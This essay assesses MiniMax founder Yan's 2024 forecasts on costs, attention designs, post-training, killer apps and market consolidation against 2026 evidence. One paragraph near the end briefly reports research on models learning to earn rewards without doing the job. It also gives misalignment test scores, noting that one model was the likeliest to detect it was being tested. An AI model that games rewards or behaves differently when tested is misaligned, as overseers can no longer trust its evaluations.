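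A ranking does not show how far apart the models are, and this one came at a bad time for Chinese developers because Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI had all released new models in the first three days of September. Still, American companies were ahead in both this ranking and the Arena scores in 2026, and both results are consistent with Yan's view that the last stretch is the hardest.

The reasons he gives for the gap have shifted. In 2024 he mentioned China's larger number of engineers as an advantage. In the podcast he said computing power was a constant constraint, especially for a Chinese company, though he thought this had made his staff better engineers and researchers. Private investment in AI in 2025 was 23 times as large in the United States ($285.9 billion) as in China ($12.4 billion), according to the Stanford figures that 汤 cites, which leave out government spending.

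Yan hopes to make up for this with post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on raw data, in which it attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Each attempt uses inference, so a company that runs its models cheaply can do more post-training for the same money. He told Burns that MiniMax might one day have the largest post-training system and reach the front of the field that way. The American companies can spend their larger budgets on the same kind of training, so MiniMax would have to be much more efficient for this to work.

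## Prices, users and competitors since 2024

Yan's case for low prices depended on falling costs, and MiniMax tried to lower its costs by redesigning its models. In August 2024 it announced abab 7, a model that would combine a mixture of experts with linear attention. A mixture of experts runs only part of the network for each token, and linear attention needs far less computation on long texts than ordinary "full" attention.

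### From linear attention to sparse attention

*MiniMax-01* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2025), which Yan co-wrote, presented models with both features in January 2025. M1 followed in June. It has 456 billion parameters but uses only 45.9 billion of them for each token. Seven of every eight layers use linear attention and the eighth uses full attention. Chen and colleagues calculated that M1 needs less than half as much computation as DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 to write 64,000 tokens, and about a quarter as much to write 100,000. These are theoretical counts of operations, so the saving in money may have been smaller.

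M1 also drew attention for its low training cost. Chen and colleagues put the rent for 512 chips over three weeks at $534,700. *China’s MiniMax debuts M1 AI model that it says costs 200x less* (Sternlicht, 2025) compared this with estimates of more than $100 million for GPT-4o. But MiniMax's figure covers only the reinforcement learning. It excludes the cost of training the model M1 was built on and then training that model on another 7.5 trillion tokens, so the true ratio is well below 200.

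In October 2025 MiniMax released M2 and went back to full attention. Haohai Sun, who led M2's initial training, explained the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, which MiniMax published on 30 October. While MiniMax was developing its January models, a mixture of linear and full attention had looked as good as full attention on the usual benchmarks, such as MMLU. At a larger scale, the mixture showed "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks", which require a model to combine several pieces of information. The team devised substitute tests for this weakness and improved the design until it seemed to match full attention, but nobody knew whether the result would hold in still larger models.

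This is good evidence that a cost saving raised the error rate, although Haohai Sun gives no figures. Other problems also contributed to the decision. Linear attention was more sensitive to rounding in the calculations, and the software for running it was less mature, so some of the theoretical saving disappeared in practice. Both the decision and Haohai Sun's remark that "A useless model is useless even if it's free" fit the order of priorities Yan had set in 2024.

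MiniMax found savings elsewhere in M2. According to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, the model uses 9.8 billion of its 229.9 billion parameters for each token, about a fifth as many as M1 used.

In 2026, the company tried a third kind of attention for M3. The method, described in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026), divides the earlier text into blocks of 128 tokens. A small part of the model scores the blocks with little computation and picks 16, and the main part then applies ordinary attention only to those 2,048 tokens. With a million tokens of text, this cuts the computation for attention by a factor of 28.4. The measured gains in speed are smaller, 14.2 times for reading and 7.6 times for writing, because choosing and fetching the blocks takes time.

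The saving depends heavily on length. The paper's formula gives a saving of about 16 times at 130,000 tokens and 6 times at 33,000. A short chat fits within the 2,048 tokens and saves nothing. Sparse attention therefore helps mainly with agents and long documents, and hardly at all with the brief conversations that made up much of AI use in 2024.

To check whether sparse attention added errors, Lai and colleagues trained two matching models of 109 billion parameters, one with full attention and one with sparse. The full version scored 67.0% on MMLU and the sparse one 67.2%, and each was slightly ahead on some other tests. A model converted from full to sparse attention partway through training did about two points worse at finding and ranking passages in long texts, and the researchers acknowledge that a gap in retrieval remains. The results are encouraging, but MiniMax's earlier design also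 passed its first benchmarks, and its weakness appeared only in larger models.

### Another tenfold fall in costs

In his keynote, which MiniMax published, at the July 2025 conference, Yan said the inference cost of leading models had fallen tenfold in a year. He thought it could fall tenfold again "in the next year or two", which means between July 2026 and July 2027.

The best test so far comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or by a factor of 13 a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of doctoral-level science for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, about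 725 times less.

That example is much faster than average, and the decline also slows with time. The price of a new level of performance falls at a rate of 75 times a year at first, but two years later the rate is only 4.7 times. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates that differ between two mathematics tests. Yan's forecast survives even the slowest of these rates:

| Estimate | Fall per year | Time for a tenfold fall |
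|---|---|---|
| MATH 500, cost of a correct answer | 24.5 times | 9 months |
| Epoch AI's average | 13 times | 11 months |
| Epoch AI, after two years | 4.7 times | 18 months |
| AIME 2024, cost of a correct answer | 3.2 times | Just under 24 months |

At Epoch AI's average rate, the forecast came true by about June 2026, slightly before Yan's earliest date. However, Epoch AI measured the prices customers pay, while Yan was talking about the cost of inference. Prices can fall even if costs don't, because a provider can accept a smaller profit or a larger loss. The forecast has very probably come true for prices. It has likely come true for costs too, but this is unproven.

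It is also unclear what Yan meant by "leading models". Epoch AI tracks the price of answers of a fixed quality, but somebody who always wants the best model available may see no fall in price. This happened with Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026. 智东西's *“智能vs成本”这道送命题，被MiniMax破解了？* (2026), an article on whether MiniMax has escaped the choice between intelligence and cost, reports that Moonshot raised its price per million tokens from 6.5 yuan to 20 for input and from 27 yuan to 100 for output. The model has about 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 linked chips.

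Two days after the release, Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions because it needed its computing power for existing users. Demand exceeded supply even though developers were paying more than three times the old price. This supports Yan's view that better models bring users, but counts against the view that users mainly want low prices.

Lower token prices don't necessarily mean smaller bills. Yan said in the keynote that a chat had used a few thousand tokens a year earlier, while a single session with an agent could now use millions. If the price per token falls tenfold and a job needs a thousand times as many tokens, the job costs a hundred times as much. It may still be worth the money, since the agent does work the chat could not.

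### Cheap inference as a route to better models

When he presented MiniMax's half-year results in August 2026, Yan said that only a company that minimizes the cost of a unit of intelligence can maximize intelligence. He was now describing lower costs as a way to improve the model, whereas in 2024 he had seen them mainly as a way to win users.

The argument depends on inference making up a large share of post-training. In reinforcement learning, a model runs inference each time it attempts a task. Developers also use inference to produce artificial training data and test each new version. According to 汤, Lawrence Burns compared cheap inference on his podcast to cheap practice balls in golf, because if two players have the same budget, the one who pays less per ball gets more practice. Chen and colleagues had already noted in the M1 paper that a model's attempts at tasks are often the main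 bottleneck in reinforcement learning.

The benefit of cheaper inference depends on its share of the post-training budget. If inference takes 70% of the budget and becomes ten times cheaper, the same money buys 2.7 times as much post-training. If it takes 90%, the same money buys 5.3 times as much. The cheaper method also has to be as accurate as the old one, or it will impair training. While training M1, Chen and colleagues found that small differences in numerical precision between the inference and training software stopped the model from improving until the team fixed them.

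This reasoning has partly replaced MiniMax's 2024 view that user feedback improves models. At the Shanghai Forum, Xue (2026), a vice president of MiniMax, said that internet companies improve by gathering users and data, but that traffic is "no longer that relevant" for developers of large models. If he is right, attracting more users with low prices did less to improve models than MiniMax suggested in 2024, though users would still bring in money for research.

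Evidence from two American companies supports the first half of Yan's argument, that post-training can improve a model a great deal. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published figures on Anthropic's models, two weeks after OpenAI had done the same for its own. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. He uses pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before any reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on these figures, sets the loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on an index that combines many benchmarks:

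| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, yet o3 scored 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the best first stage of training of the four OpenAI models but scored below o1 and o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also show a smaller gain, from 130 to 140.5, with no change in loss.

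Kaplan also argues that better algorithms have contributed more than computing power to recent progress. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that the company has confirmed this figure includes post-training, though a reply there points out that the strongest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. This evidence suggests that a developer with limited computing power can make up for a smaller training run with clever design, as Yan has argued since 2024.

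But developers need more than a training run. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource, because experiments, artificial data and reinforcement learning consume so much of it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is over $100 million a day, close to MiniMax's revenue for the first half of the year. MiniMax also gives away part of any efficiency advantage, since it has published M3 and the code for running sparse attention quickly.

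Heavy reinforcement learning can also lead to more errors, because a model trained on a task that rewards the wrong thing learns to earn the reward instead of doing the job. Kaplan therefore worries about developers who apply intensive reinforcement learning to small, cheap models. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, its small Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and its much larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. He considers this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the models tested to detect that it was being tested.

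### The killer app

Yan said in July 2024 that an AI application on the scale of WeChat or TikTok was at least three years away. That estimate was too cautious if one appears before July 2027.

Judged by its number of users, ChatGPT has a good claim to be a killer app, and to have become one earlier than Yan forecast. OpenAI reported 200 million weekly users in August 2024, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a figure of 800 million in October 2025. TikTok had announced a billion monthly users in 2021, and WeChat has about 1.4 billion. Since a monthly count is normally higher than a weekly one, ChatGPT had probably come close to TikTok's 2021 figure within 15 months of Yan's forecast. Yan could reply that people spend far more time in WeChat and TikTok, or that he was thinking of something other than a chatbot, since ChatGPT already existed when he said that there was no killer app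 yet.

OpenClaw, an agent that carries out tasks for its users, is a different sort of candidate. Xue described its arrival in early 2026 as an earthquake, because people could use a model to get things done instead of just asking it questions. He gave no number of users, so it is hard to compare with WeChat. He said that with the most expensive models, a user could run up a bill of $500 to $1,000 in two or three days, and he credited MiniMax's cheaper model with making the agent affordable to many more people. He also said that OpenClaw's creator had built it with that model and promoted it.

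Xue was advertising his company, but the mechanism is plausible. Cutting token prices saved almost nothing in the earlier example, where a one-cent answer cost a dollar to check. But when an agent costs hundreds of dollars in a few days, token prices can easily be the main obstacle, and a tenfold cut determines whether an ordinary person can afford to use it.

General figures show that AI use has grown rapidly, but they don't separate the effects of price and quality. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled. According to 智东西, customers used 20 times as many MiniMax tokens in July 2026 as in January.

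MiniMax's growth came largely from businesses, which provided about 80% of its recurring revenue in August 2026. In 2024 the company had been well known for consumer apps such as Xingye. Xue named programming as the first field in which models had improved enough to speed up their own development. Cheap tokens are especially useful in programming because computers can check much of the work. Much of the spread of AI that Yan hoped for has taken place inside other companies' software, so it isn't attributed to any single app.

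### More than five companies

Yan's forecast that only five large model companies would remain has no deadline, so it cannot have been proved wrong yet. In late 2026 there were still at least ten. The American ones included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In China, 智东西 lists very large models from Moonshot, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, and Zhipu AI and MiniMax were also still competing.

Under a stricter definition, which counts only companies ahead of every Chinese developer, the number of survivors is close to Yan's. Models from outside China held the top six places in Artificial Analysis's September ranking, so at most six companies met that definition, and fewer if any company had more than one model in the top six. MiniMax itself would not count as a survivor.

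Xue agreed with Yan that the field was narrowing. He said that only a handful of companies could still launch leading models, and that some technology giants had spent heavily without producing one. But he expected the field to settle at a "high single-digit number", because models differ in what they do best. Yan had moved toward this view by July 2025, when he told the conference that AI would not become a monopoly. His reasons were that developers train their models for different goals, many applications combine several models, and openly available models were catching up.

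His expectation about newcomers looks weaker. In 2024 he expected new companies to take between 10% and 30% of the market and established ones to take the rest. Six of the ten developers above are newcomers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. This count does not measure market share, but the established firms have clearly not displaced the newcomers. Zhu Xiaohu predicted that no independent model company would exist by 2029. That deadline is more than two years away, and MiniMax remains independent.

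### Whether low prices pay

MiniMax's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $116.6 million, 283% more than a year earlier, according to 汤. Its adjusted net loss was $293 million, or about $2.50 for every dollar of revenue. By August its annualized recurring revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, had passed $800 million.

Zhang Peng objected in 2024 that very low prices made no business sense. MiniMax's accounts are partial evidence against this. 智东西 reports that the company's gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service) grew by 465%. This was faster than revenue grew, so the company kept more of each dollar of revenue than a year before. Overall, its sales covered their direct costs, and the losses came from other spending, such as research. A service can evidently be profitable at low prices, but it is less certain that the profit will ever be large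 enough to pay for the next model.

Yan told Burns that AI companies will make money by continually lowering the cost of inference rather than raising prices. This works as long as costs fall faster than competition forces prices down. Investors have become much less confident that they will. MiniMax's shares fell 88%, from HK$1,330 to HK$156, by November 2026. The company was then worth HK$54.9 billion, or about $7 billion, still nearly three times its reported valuation when Yan spoke in Shanghai.
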